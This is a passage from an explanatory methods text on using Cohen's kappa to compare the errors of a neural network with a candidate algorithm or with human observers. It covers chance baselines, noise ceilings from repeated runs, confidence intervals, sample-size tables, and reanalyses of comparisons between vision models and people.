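The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The corrected score then has the same form as κ.

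In the multiple-choice version of the 400 sums, the candidate and the network chose the same wrong answer on 36 of the 140 items that at least one of them failed, or 25.7%. If *h̄* is 0.40, the expected value is 0.40 × 0.143, or 5.7%, and the corrected score is 0.21.

This baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for shared difficulty. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that the fraction assumes a model is equally likely to fail every question. With 200 easy and 200 hard sums, unrelated systems would share 50 errors, and at least one system would fail 150 sums. The fraction should then be 50/150, or 0.333, instead of 0.143, which lowers the corrected score from 0.21 to 0.14.

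Tieman and Markou found that wrong answers from two different models matched as much as 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly over the wrong options, so the question-specific baseline can make a large difference.

When a candidate gives one definite answer to each item, a simpler baseline is the share of the other models' wrong answers that equal the candidate's. If the candidate predicts 302 for 147 + 255, this share is 6/10. A match on that item is therefore weak evidence that the network follows the candidate's procedure, unless the other models wrote 302 because they follow it too. The choice of comparison models matters as much here as it does for strata.

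### One procedure, unrelated errors

The upper reference value has to allow for slips. Suppose two networks both add by the school method, which is always correct, but each slips on a random quarter of the sums. Their errors are independent, so their κ will be 0 on average. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, this is the case in which θ is the same for every item. Two systems can therefore use the same procedure and still have a κ of zero.

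Alvarez and Konkle, in *Decision-margin consistency*, accept this point for people, whose answers vary from one trial to the next. They write that if two systems were deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same input, a low κ would justify concluding that they process information differently. This exception is too broad, because a deterministic network can get a particular sum wrong every time due to some accidental detail of its weights that is unrelated to its general procedure. A second network with the same procedure but different accidental details would fail on other sums.

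Raju and Netrapalli (2026) provide evidence in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that many language model errors are of this kind. They argue that a model doing a long, repetitive task attends slightly too much to irrelevant parts of the input, and that it makes a mistake when these small disturbances add up to more than some threshold. In their formula, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is the probability that the squares of *q* random draws from a standard normal distribution sum to less than *q* / (*rc*²), where *r* is a noise rate and *q* is roughly the number of ways the output can go wrong.

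They fitted these two parameters to three models on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula usually matched the measured accuracy well, even in tasks where the prompt spelled out the algorithm, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models there probably had the right algorithm but carried it out unreliably. However, Raju and Netrapalli tested only how accuracy changes with length. They didn't check whether the errors at a given length fall on random items, as slips would.

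The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. It worked once the prompt prescribed an algorithm, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching between algorithms. An investigator who sees such a curve should consider testing a separate candidate for each range of lengths.

### The highest κ that slips allow

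Suppose the candidate fails exactly half of the items and the network follows its procedure, except that a slip reverses the right/wrong mark on a random share ε of the items. The two then agree on a share 1 − ε of the items. Because the candidate fails half of them, the expected agreement is 0.5, and

κ = (1 − ε − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − 2ε.

A slip rate of 5% therefore lowers the highest possible κ from 1 to 0.90. The copy model of Klein and colleagues shows why the loss is twice the slip rate. Reversing 5% of the marks has the same average effect as copying the candidate on 90% of the items and tossing a fair coin on the other 10%, since half of the tosses agree with the candidate.

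A slip can reverse the mark in both directions if there are only two plausible answers, as with a leading digit that depends on one carry. If the answer could be any number, a slip on a sum that the candidate gets wrong will usually produce another wrong answer. Slips then only spoil right answers, and the limit on a balanced set is 1 − ε. Both limits are lower when the candidate fails few items. These are the values for a slip rate of 5%:

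| Items the candidate fails | Highest κ if slips reverse the mark | Highest κ if slips only spoil right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 4.5% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The 4.5% row is for the version of the lookahead rule that never carries when in doubt, tested on random three-digit sums. A network that follows this rule but slips on one sum in twenty can't reach a κ much above 0.6 with it. Geirhos and colleagues call the few errors that accurate systems make the most informative trials, which is reasonable if the errors come from the procedure. But if the procedure rarely fails, most of the errors may be slips.

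### Estimating the upper value from repeated runs

The simplest way to estimate a network's slip rate is to run it twice on the same items. On a balanced set, two runs have the same mark if neither slips or both do, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². The κ between the runs is then (1 − 2ε)², the square of the highest κ that the candidate can reach. So if ρ is the κ between two runs,

highest κ with the candidate = √ρ.

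Using ρ itself as the limit would set it too low. With a slip rate of 5%, two runs of the network have a κ of 0.81 with each other, but the correct candidate has a κ of 0.90 with either run, because only the network slips. When both systems are noisy, as when comparing a network with a person, the limit is the square root of the product of their two ρ values.

For the six image models in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, κ between runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. A candidate with the same accuracy as the model could therefore reach a κ of at most 0.80 with the least consistent model and 0.98 with the most consistent.

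For unbalanced item sets, the same limit holds for the φ correlation, which equals κ when the accuracies are the same. The limit also follows from the Eckhardt–Lee formula if we treat two runs of one network as two programs from the same population and let θ(*x*) be the chance that the network fails item *x* on any one run. The formula gives both reference values, the lower from the variation in difficulty across unrelated systems and the upper from the variation across repeated runs of one network.

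Dividing the measured correlation by its limit gives a *noise-corrected correlation*, an estimate of how well the candidate would match the network if slips averaged out. Averaging more runs also raises the limit. If two single runs correlate at ρ, the reliability of an average of *k* runs is

*k*ρ / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ],

known as the Spearman–Brown formula, and the limit is the square root of this value.

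Alvarez and Konkle showed 45 people outline drawings of objects, each one twice. A person's two sets of marks correlated at 0.55 on average, and those of two different people at 0.33. The noise-corrected correlation between people is therefore 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60. Averaging each person's two trials should raise the reliability from 0.55 to 0.71 and the correlation between people to 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.43, which matches the value they measured.

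They also square the 0.55 and conclude that up to 69% of the variation in single answers is noise. If the noise is independent between trials, the correlation between trials is already the share of variation that is not noise, so noise makes up 45%. Squaring the correlation sets the upper reference value too low and makes the candidate look better than it is.

All these corrections assume that slips on different runs are independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with 15 models that estimated numerical quantities. After a model's average error on each item was subtracted, repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. The average errors correlated strongly between different models, at 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. Averaging repeated answers would therefore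 remove the slips but not the errors that the models share.

Alvarez and Konkle recommend at least two trials per item, the minimum for estimating noise. Two trials are enough to estimate the overall limit but not to measure a particular item's difficulty. If a person answers an item correctly 75% of the time, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 300 trials. For groups of people, researchers often split the participants in half and correlate the halves' average scores. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, did this with 20 people per memory task and found that their best models reached 64% of the consistency among people.

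### Using the margin instead of the mark

An investigator who has a network's internal scores for each possible answer can reduce the effect of slips without repeating any runs. Alvarez and Konkle define the *decision margin* of an item as the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, divided by √2. A large positive margin means that the network was far from making an error, and a negative margin means that it erred. For people, they use the share of correct responses to each item instead. *Decision-margin consistency* is the Pearson correlation between two systems' margins over all items.

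Unlike κ, this measure uses the items that both systems get right. A network following a graded carry rule should have a small margin on 147 + 255, where the lower digits add up to 102, and a larger one when they add up to 150, even if it solves both. For this comparison, a candidate needs a graded output, such as the distance of the lower digits' sum from 100.

The drawback is that the margin measures difficulty directly. Alvarez and Konkle assume that two systems with similar procedures will find the same items hard, but the trivial and impossible images show that very different networks also find the same items hard. In their own data, decision-margin consistency was higher than κ for both pairs of networks and pairs of people. The lower reference value is therefore even more important, and the investigator should again shuffle within strata, this time using the margins.

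### What temperature zero settles

Language models usually choose each piece of text at random according to its probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable option, which removes slips caused by random choice, but two other problems remain.

A model's answers can vary even when the random seed is fixed. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order gives slightly different probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed makes the sampling repeatable, but preventing this variation requires software whose results don't depend on the batch. Reusing stored calculations from earlier requests can have a similar effect.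 *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the software running the model changed.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations hardly affect probabilities near 0 or 1 but are significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided. For the lookahead rule, the affected items would be mostly those where the tens digits add to 9, which are also the ones that test the rule. The investigator should therefore repeat the runs even at temperature zero, ideally with the same software throughout.

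Second, identical answers don't show that a network makes no slips, because at temperature zero it may repeat the same slip each time. Two runs would then have a κ of 1, and the estimated limit for the candidate would also be 1, although many of the errors may come from accidental details that no general procedure could predict.

A better estimate comes from changing something that doesn't affect the candidate's prediction. The lookahead rule gives the same prediction for 147 + 255 and 255 + 147, and for the same sum with different wording around it. If the network gets one version right and the other wrong, the cause lies outside the rule. The κ between two such versions can replace ρ in the formula for the limit. This limit applies only to this candidate, since a more detailed one might explain why the order matters.

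The original κ of 0.47 can be judged by where it falls between the two reference values. In the example with 200 easy and 200 hard sums, the lower value is 0.33. If the κ between two versions of the items is 0.81, the upper value is 0.90, and the candidate's score lies only 24% of the way from 0.33 to 0.90. If that κ is 0.36, the upper value is 0.60, and the same score lies halfway. In the second case the candidate may describe the network quite well, but the range is only 0.27 wide, so it takes more items to tell a good candidate from an unrelated system.

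## How many items are needed

Another set of 400 addition problems would give a somewhat different κ. If the candidate and the network each solve 75% of the problems and share 60 errors, κ is 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.57. Intervals computed this way should contain the true κ, the value over all problems of that kind, in 95% of experiments. If the two reference values are 0.33 and 0.60, this interval covers about three quarters of the range between them, so the candidate could be little better than an unrelated system or nearly as good as the network's slips allow.

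### Calculating the interval

The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty from the data already collected. The investigator draws 400 items at random from the 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Every item keeps both of its marks, the candidate's and the network's. The investigator then calculates κ for this resample, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the values. In Python, with `r` and `s` as arrays of the two systems' marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

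```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def kappa(r, s):
    observed = np.mean(r == s)
    expected = r.mean() * s.mean() + (1 - r.mean()) * (1 - s.mean())
    return (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)

draws = []
for _ in range(2000):
    i = rng.integers(len(r), size=len(r))
    draws.append(kappa(r[i], s[i]))
low, high = np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5])
```

Klein and colleagues recommend this method for κ and note that it also works for related scores such as CAPA. The code recalculates the expected agreement in every resample, as Athreya and Malladi do, because the two accuracies are estimates too.

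A formula gives nearly the same interval without any resampling. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, derived the *standard error* of κ, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true value. For right/wrong marks and two systems with the same accuracy *p*, it reduces to

SE = √{(1 − κ) [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))] / *n*}.

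In the example, the standard error is √(1.037 / 400), or 0.051. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of κ, so it runs from 0.37 to 0.57.

If both systems were 95% accurate and κ were still 0.47, the standard error would be 0.100 and the interval would run from 0.27 to 0.66. Each system would then make only 20 errors, about ten of them joint, and one more joint error would raise κ by 0.05, compared with 0.01 at 75% accuracy. To get the standard error back down to 0.051, the investigator would need about 1,560 items, roughly four times as many.

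Cohen had published a simpler formula in 1960, √[*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*] / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed and *p*ₑ the expected agreement. It treats the expected agreement as known, and in the 1969 paper he and his co-authors showed that it tends to overestimate the standard error. In the two examples it gives 0.053 and 0.115. *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations* (Cesana and Antonelli, 2026) explains that researchers often still plan with the old formula because the correct one requires the full table of agreements and disagreements, which nobody has before the experiment. For right/wrong marks this isn't a problem, since the two accuracies and κ determine all four cells of the table. Planning with the old formula would add 10% to the number of items at 75% accuracy and 32% at 95%.

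Anyone who programs the full formula should test it on the worked example by Fleiss and colleagues, which has 200 cases, a κ of 0.429 and a variance of 0.002885. The chapter *Confidence Intervals for Kappa* in the NCSS software manual misprints the formula, and the printed version gives a negative variance for that example.

The formula assumes that κ varies symmetrically around its true value. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that this works poorly for two raters with fewer than about 30 items, or when agreement is above about 0.90. In their example, two obstetricians judge 20 recordings of babies' heart rates, giving a κ of 0.69 with an interval from 0.38 to 1.00. The bootstrap may do better when agreement is very high, but no method works well with very few items.

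### Testing against independent systems

To test whether a κ of 0.47 could arise by chance, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of systems whose errors are independent. The measured accuracies are uncertain, so each simulation first draws an accuracy for each system from the values that fit the data. It then generates right/wrong marks for the two systems separately and calculates κ. The p-value is the share of simulations in which κ is at least as far from zero as the measured one.

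When the accuracies are equal, the simulated values have a standard error of about 1/√*n*, whatever the accuracy. With 400 items, the standard error is 0.05, so a value of 0.47 is more than nine standard errors from zero. Almost no simulation would reach it, so the investigator can report only that the p-value is below one divided by the number of simulations.

The standard error 1/√*n* is valid for this test but not for a confidence interval. According to Vanbelle and colleagues, common statistics programs often print the standard error for κ = 0, and intervals based on it tend to be too narrow. At 75% accuracy the mistake would go unnoticed, because that standard error is almost the same as the correct one (0.050 and 0.051). At 95% accuracy, the interval would be half as wide as it should be.

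Ruling out independence is also a weak result. Cesana and Antonelli call testing κ = 0 "absolutely not interesting", because researchers want to know whether agreement exceeds some acceptable minimum. For a candidate algorithm, this minimum is the lower reference value. In the example with 200 easy and 200 hard sums, unrelated systems reach 0.33, just below the interval from 0.37 to 0.57. Shuffling the marks within groups of equally difficult items tests directly against the lower reference value.

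### Simulating the experiment in advance

Before the experiment there is nothing to resample. Klein and colleagues therefore generate artificial data from their copy model. Adapted to a candidate algorithm, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the candidate's share of errors *x*, the network's share *y*, and the κ to plan for.
2. Calculate the copy probability *c* = κ/*f*, where *f* = 2*x*(1 − *x*) / [*x*(1 − *y*) + *y*(1 − *x*)], and *u* = (*y* − *cx*) / (1 − *c*).
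3. Run the candidate on the planned items to get its marks. For each item, copy the mark with probability *c*, and otherwise make the network err with probability *u*.
4. Calculate κ, repeat a few thousand times with fresh items, and measure the width of the middle 95% of the values.
5. Change the number of items until the width is acceptable.

For a candidate that fails 10% of items, a network that fails 15% and a planned κ of 0.4, *f* is 0.82, *c* is 0.49 and *u* is 0.20. If *u* is below 0 or above 1, no pair of systems with the given accuracies can have the planned κ.

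Klein and colleagues describe copying exactly *c* × *n* marks in every simulation. In a real experiment this number would vary by chance, so the third step above is to decide separately for each item whether to copy its mark. In the 400-item example, fixing the number of copies would make the interval about 13% too narrow, and the investigator would plan for about a quarter fewer items than needed.

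The simulations also showed that the measured κ is too low on average when accuracy is close to 100% or 0% and there are few items. Suppose two systems are each 99% accurate and their true κ is 0.5. On 100 items, there is a 22% chance that both get everything right, which leaves κ undefined, and a 29% chance that exactly one does, which makes κ 0. The same problem affects the bootstrap. If a network made only three errors, about 5% of the resamples will contain none of them, and κ will be 0 or undefined in those resamples.

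Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%, but no higher than 90%. With 1,000 items and a κ of 0.47, the formula gives an interval 0.13 wide at 75% accuracy, 0.18 at 90% and 0.25 at 95%. So 1,000 items are enough to clearly distinguish a κ of 0.47 from 0.33 at 75% accuracy, but at 95% the interval starts at about 0.34 and barely excludes 0.33.

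These recommendations are a compromise between avoiding perfect scores and keeping human participants motivated, since few people enjoy a task that they fail half the time. Motivation isn't a concern when testing programs and networks, so the items can be harder. If both systems got half the items right, the same interval would take about a quarter fewer items than if both got 75% right.

### When errors are rare

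On simple tasks, networks are often far more than 90% accurate. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, 319,972 additions of two three-digit numbers with a result below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of them (1.04%) wrong, so an investigator who wants 100 errors needs about 9,600 random sums.

With errors this rare, the number of items hardly matters in itself. If each system makes *m* errors, the standard error is approximately

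√[κ(1 − κ)(2 − κ) / (2*m*)],

which no longer contains *n*. For 100 errors and a κ of 0.5, the interval is 0.17 wide, whether the errors come from 10,000 sums or a million.

The error rate is hard to know in advance because it depends on the prompt. In smaller tests by Sun and colleagues, the same model was 98.3% accurate without solved examples in the prompt and 98.6% accurate with two. At these rates, getting 100 errors would take about 5,900 or 7,100 sums. Baeumel and colleagues, using other prompts and possibly another version of Gemma 2 2B, found that the model got the leading digit wrong in 7.8% of problems, a rate at which about 1,300 sums would yield 100 errors. A pilot test doesn't help much unless it is large. If the network makes ten errors in 1,000 sums, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. It is easier to keep generating random sums until the network has made the planned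 number of errors.

Sometimes the investigator can test every item. There are 320,400 sums of the kind that Sun and colleagues used, so they tested nearly all of them. A κ calculated from all 320,400 has no sampling error for that set of sums. It could still change if the model were run again, and it does not measure agreement on longer numbers.

The network would make errors more often on longer numbers, but some would be of a different kind, such as misaligned digits. Choosing items on which the candidate algorithms disagree usually reduces the number of items needed by far more.

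Sample-size advice from other fields seldom allows for errors this rare. *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, by He, Baker and colleagues, argues that 200 items or fewer are often enough to check whether two people label texts consistently, although earlier work had called for 400 to 2,000. In their simulations with 200 items and a true κ of 0.5, the measured κ exceeded 0.6 in 4.7% of cases. But their simulated raters used both labels about equally often, which corresponds to two systems with 50% accuracy. If the systems were 95% accurate, the measured κ would exceed 0.6 in roughly a quarter of such experiments.

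Measures of wrong-answer agreement depend on joint errors, which are rarer still. In the multiple-choice example, the network and the algorithm gave the same wrong answer in 36 of 60 joint errors. This 60% share is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and reducing that to five points would take nearly 400 joint errors.

### Two candidates on the same items

Suppose a rival candidate also fails 100 of the 400 problems, 80 of which the original candidate fails too. The network's errors are distributed like this:

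| Problems failed by | Number of problems | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates | 80 | 46 |
| Only the original candidate | 20 | 14 |
| Only the rival | 20 | 2 |
| Neither | 280 | 38 |

The original candidate's κ is 0.47 (interval 0.37 to 0.57), and the rival's is 0.31 (0.20 to 0.41). These intervals overlap, but that doesn't necessarily mean the data can't separate the two candidates.

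To compare the two candidates properly, the investigator calculates both κ values on each bootstrap resample and records the difference. The difference is 0.16, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.24, so the original candidate is clearly better. Because both κ values come from the same problems and the same network errors, they rise and fall together, and much of this variation cancels out in the difference. Athreya and Malladi make the same point about comparing models that have seen the same images.

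The gap comes from the 40 problems that exactly one of the two candidates fails. The network's result, right or wrong, matches the original candidate's on 32 of them and the rival's on the other eight.

### Templates and trained copies

The bootstrap and the formula both assume that items are drawn independently, which is often untrue of word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition problems from a standard collection and created many versions of each by changing the numbers. If the wording of one problem causes a network to make errors, the network may fail every version, and ten such failures provide little more evidence than one. An early mistake in an answer can also affect later steps, so Sun and colleagues used only one calculation step from each of the model's answers.

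When items share templates, the bootstrap has to draw whole templates, each with all its items. If every template has *m* items, the variance of κ grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the effects on κ of items from the same template. If the 400 problems came from 40 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 2.8. This would raise the standard error from 0.051 to 0.085 and widen the interval to 0.30–0.63. The 400 problems would give about as much precision as 143 independent ones. Writing new templates therefore helps more than writing more versions of existing ones.

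Reworded versions of a sum, pairs such as 147 + 255 and 255 + 147, and repeated runs of one item do not count as independent items. An investigator who runs 400 sums five times each has 400 groups of five related marks, not 2,000 independent items.

An investigator testing a hypothesis about one particular network only needs to sample items, but a claim about all networks trained in a certain way requires several copies, each trained from different random starting weights. Suppose five copies have κ values of 0.35, 0.42, 0.47, 0.50 and 0.59 with the candidate. With only five copies, the 95% interval around their average of 0.47 runs from about 0.35 to 0.58. This is slightly wider than the interval for a single network on 400 items, and testing each copy on a million items would not remove the real differences among the copies.

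All five copies are normally tested on the same items, so that interval still leaves out some of the uncertainty about items. Resampling both copies and items accounts for both sources of uncertainty, but five copies are too few for this to be reliable. Reporting each copy's κ as well as the average is safer, because one unusual copy can change the average a great deal. Vanbelle and colleagues calculated a κ of 0.45 for a group of five obstetricians, and 0.75 when they left out the one who called recordings abnormal far more often than the others.

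An investigator can also score the candidate against the share of copies that get each item right, as Athreya and Malladi did with their ten human observers. This measures how well the candidate predicts the errors the copies share, and gives less weight to errors that only one copy makes.

### Answers that can't be parsed

A candidate program always returns an answer, but a language model may refuse, write several numbers or ignore the requested format. Athreya and Malladi exclude such responses on the grounds that they show how well a model follows instructions, not how it perceives images. They excluded at most six of 80 images (7.5%). They point out that excluding a share ν of the items can shift a simple percentage by at most ν.

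κ can shift by much more than that if errors are rare. Suppose eight of 400 answers are unparseable, and on the remaining 392 the candidate and the network each make 20 errors, ten of them joint. Without the eight, κ is 0.47. If they count as errors and the candidate gets all eight items right, κ falls to 0.38. If the candidate fails all eight, it rises to 0.62.

Unparseable answers can outnumber the errors. When Sun and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to write each step of a word problem as an equation, 83% of the steps had the right format, and 94.1% of those were correct. So out of every 1,000 steps, about 170 had the wrong format and only 49 were well-formed but wrong.

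Excluding unparseable answers is reasonable if they occur at random. If they occur mostly on long or difficult items, excluding them removes many of the items that would have tested the candidate. The investigator should therefore report how many answers were unparseable and calculate κ with and without them. If the two values lead to different conclusions, a better prompt or a more flexible parser will help more than additional items.

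### Sample sizes

The table below gives the number of items for a 95% interval of a given width, for two systems with the same accuracy and a κ of 0.5. The formula by Fleiss and colleagues then simplifies to

*n* = 2.88 / [*p*(1 − *p*)*w*²],

where *w* is the full width from the lower to the upper end. If κ is 0.8, about half as many items are enough. If the accuracies differ, it is better to simulate.

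Some guides give half the width of the interval instead of the full width, which changes the number of items by a factor of four. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* recommends 784 observations for a κ of 0.70 and a "precision" of 0.05, which it describes as the width of the interval. But the interval from 784 observations is 0.10 wide, extending 0.05 to each side.

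The numbers are minimums, because they assume independent items and, even then, the interval will be wider than planned about half the time. The last column shows that an interval 0.10 wide requires about 300 errors from each system once accuracy is 90% or more. The largest number of items is more than three times the number of sums in the set that Sun and colleagues used, so an investigator aiming for that number with their set would run every sum in it.

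| Accuracy of both systems | Items for width 0.20 | Items for width 0.10 | Items for width 0.05 | Errors per system at width 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 290 | 1,150 | 4,610 | 580 |
| 75% | 380 | 1,540 | 6,150 | 380 |
| 90% | 800 | 3,200 | 12,800 | 320 |
| 95% | 1,520 | 6,070 | 24,300 | 300 |
| 98.96% (Gemma 2 2B) | 7,000 | 28,000 | 112,000 | 290 |
| 99.9% | 72,100 | 288,000 | 1,150,000 | 290 |

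## What comparisons of vision networks with humans have shown

Researchers have used error consistency mostly to compare people with networks that name the object in a picture. Several groups have reanalysed the same published data, and some of the early conclusions now look weaker.

### Drawings, silhouettes and borrowed textures

For their 2020 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues used an existing experiment in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The three main sets were edge images (which look like line drawings), black silhouettes and cue-conflict images. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the surface of a clock, and the correct answer is the shape. The table compares the ten people who saw each set with 16 standard networks. The last column gives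 the highest κ that the average accuracies allow.

| Images | Trials per person | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1,280 | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edges | 160 | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

On all three sets, pairs of networks agreed more than pairs of people did. The highest κ, 0.79, was between two networks of different design, with 121 and 18 layers. Agreement between networks and people was barely above chance on the edge and cue-conflict images. On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a κ of 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, did no better (0.066), and AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks and people very likely use different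 strategies.

Low κ values are weak evidence for this, because the accuracies were too far apart for κ to be high. Averaged over the ten observers, the highest κ that ResNet-50 could have reached on the cue-conflict images is about 0.12, and its actual κ was more than half of that. Pairs of people could have reached 0.77 on average, and their actual κ of 0.331 is 43% of that. Relative to these limits, ResNet-50 agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other.

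The error rates make the network look less like people. ResNet-50's error rate was about 13 percentage points higher on images that a typical observer failed than on the rest. When one person was compared with another, the difference was about 33 points. The best evidence that the network works differently from people doesn't require κ: the network recognised the shape in 18% of the images, and people did in 78%.

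With 160 edge images and these accuracies, a network whose errors are unrelated to a given person's will have a κ between about −0.06 and 0.06 in 95% of cases. The highest possible κ is 0.08, so even a network with the best possible agreement would be barely distinguishable from chance.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that rely on shape to different degrees. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among answers that name either the shape or the texture. As shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%, κ with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195. Part of this increase may come from accuracy, because networks that name the shape more often are also more accurate on these images, and higher accuracy raises the limit on κ.

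### Fifty-two models and 17 sets of images

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of images. They kept the three earlier sets and added sketches, photographs in the style of paintings, and 12 sets of photographs with changes such as blur, noise, rotation or low contrast. The data cover 90 observers and 85,120 trials, including 16,000 from the earlier sets.

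Only four people saw each of the 12 new sets of altered photographs. Each person judged 1,120 or 1,280 images per set, but these were divided among several conditions, such as different strengths of blur, so each condition often had only 160. Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ for each person and condition, then averaged over people, conditions and sets. They left out the easiest conditions and those in which people got fewer than 20% of the images right.

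| | Accuracy | Average κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 |
| CLIP | 71% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 83% | 0.169 |

The figures for people come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, had the highest κ of the 52 models. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, was by far the most accurate but had one of the lower κ values.

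On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflict and blur), people were generally more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On the other 12, the best models were more accurate than people, and higher accuracy brought no gain in κ. Geirhos and colleagues took the first result as a sign that more robust models make more human-like errors, but the limits on κ would produce a similar pattern. As a model that is less accurate than people improves, its accuracy gets closer to theirs, which raises its highest possible κ. If the model is already more accurate than people, improvement moves its accuracy further from theirs.

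The 2021 study also suggests that training images matter more than a network's design. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were trained on the same photographs, had κ values from 0.56 to 0.74 with each other on five sets. Between ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, κ was lower on every set, ranging from 0.09 to 0.67. The second network was probably much better at recognising stylised images, so unequal accuracy may again explain part of the gap. Still, a candidate algorithm that describes one network well may not describe another network of the same design.

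### Error bars for the rankings

The 2021 ranking had no confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added them in 2025 by resampling the trials and repeating the whole calculation, including all the averaging. The main result still held, with people agreeing with each other more than any of the 52 models agreed with them. Most differences between models were no longer clear, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

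The overall order was fairly stable. Klein and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the resampled rankings with the original one. It is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, and it averaged 0.88. By their own definition, this means two models have a 94% chance of keeping their order, not the 88% they report. About 80 of the 1,326 pairs would therefore reverse order in a typical resample, and most of these are probably close neighbours in the ranking.

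The benchmark Brain-Score also ranks models using the 2021 data, dividing each model's κ by the κ between people in the same condition. When Klein and colleagues added intervals to this ranking, a CLIP model stayed in first place, but any of the top ten could have been second.

These intervals are estimates, because Brain-Score had not stored the models' answers to individual images. Klein and colleagues simulated the answers with their copy model, using an accuracy from the middle of each model's possible range. They also simulated a separate set of network answers for each human observer. A real network gives only one set, which is compared with every observer's, so the true intervals may be wider. Comparing the models image by image might still separate some whose intervals overlap, but that requires the individual answers.

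Brain-Score's κ values also differ from those of the original benchmark. *Low-Pass Filtering* explains that Brain-Score adds a grey border to standardise the images' apparent size, which leaves fewer pixels for the picture.

### Blurred images and brief glimpses

Small changes to the images can matter more than the choice of model. Imagen, an image-generating model, had reached a κ of 0.31 with people, and earlier researchers suspected that learning to generate images had made it more human-like. Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels first, and *Low-Pass Filtering* tested whether this alone could explain the result, using a version of CLIP that doesn't generate images. Shrinking the test images the same way raised CLIP's κ from 0.28 to 0.35, and blurring them raised it to 0.37, both without retraining. The best blur removes roughly the same fine detail that people miss when they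 see an image for 200 milliseconds.

Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, but matching accuracies can't explain the higher κ. If the blur had turned correct answers into errors at random, κ would have fallen to about 0.24, so the new errors must have been mostly on images that people also find hard.

A candidate algorithm for addition could have the same problem. A network may follow the candidate's steps but receive the digits in groups of three, while the candidate reads them one at a time. The investigator can test this by putting spaces between the digits, which changes the network's input but not the candidate's prediction.

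People's errors also depend on how they see the images. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked people questions about 960 images under four viewing conditions. Of 20 models, 13 were more accurate than people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six were more accurate than people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. The less accurate type of model shared the most errors with people who only glimpsed the images. To check whether accuracy alone explained this, the researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among images of similar difficulty for people. For most models of this type, the shuffled answers resembled the brief viewers' answers about as much as the real ones did.

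### Eighty silhouettes

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 newer models on the same silhouettes. They used 80 of the 160 images for the test and the other 80 to train simple classifiers for models that can't answer in words. The ten original observers recognised 71.9% of the 80 test silhouettes. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than that, and four agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

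| | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Average pair of people | 71.9% | 0.489 |

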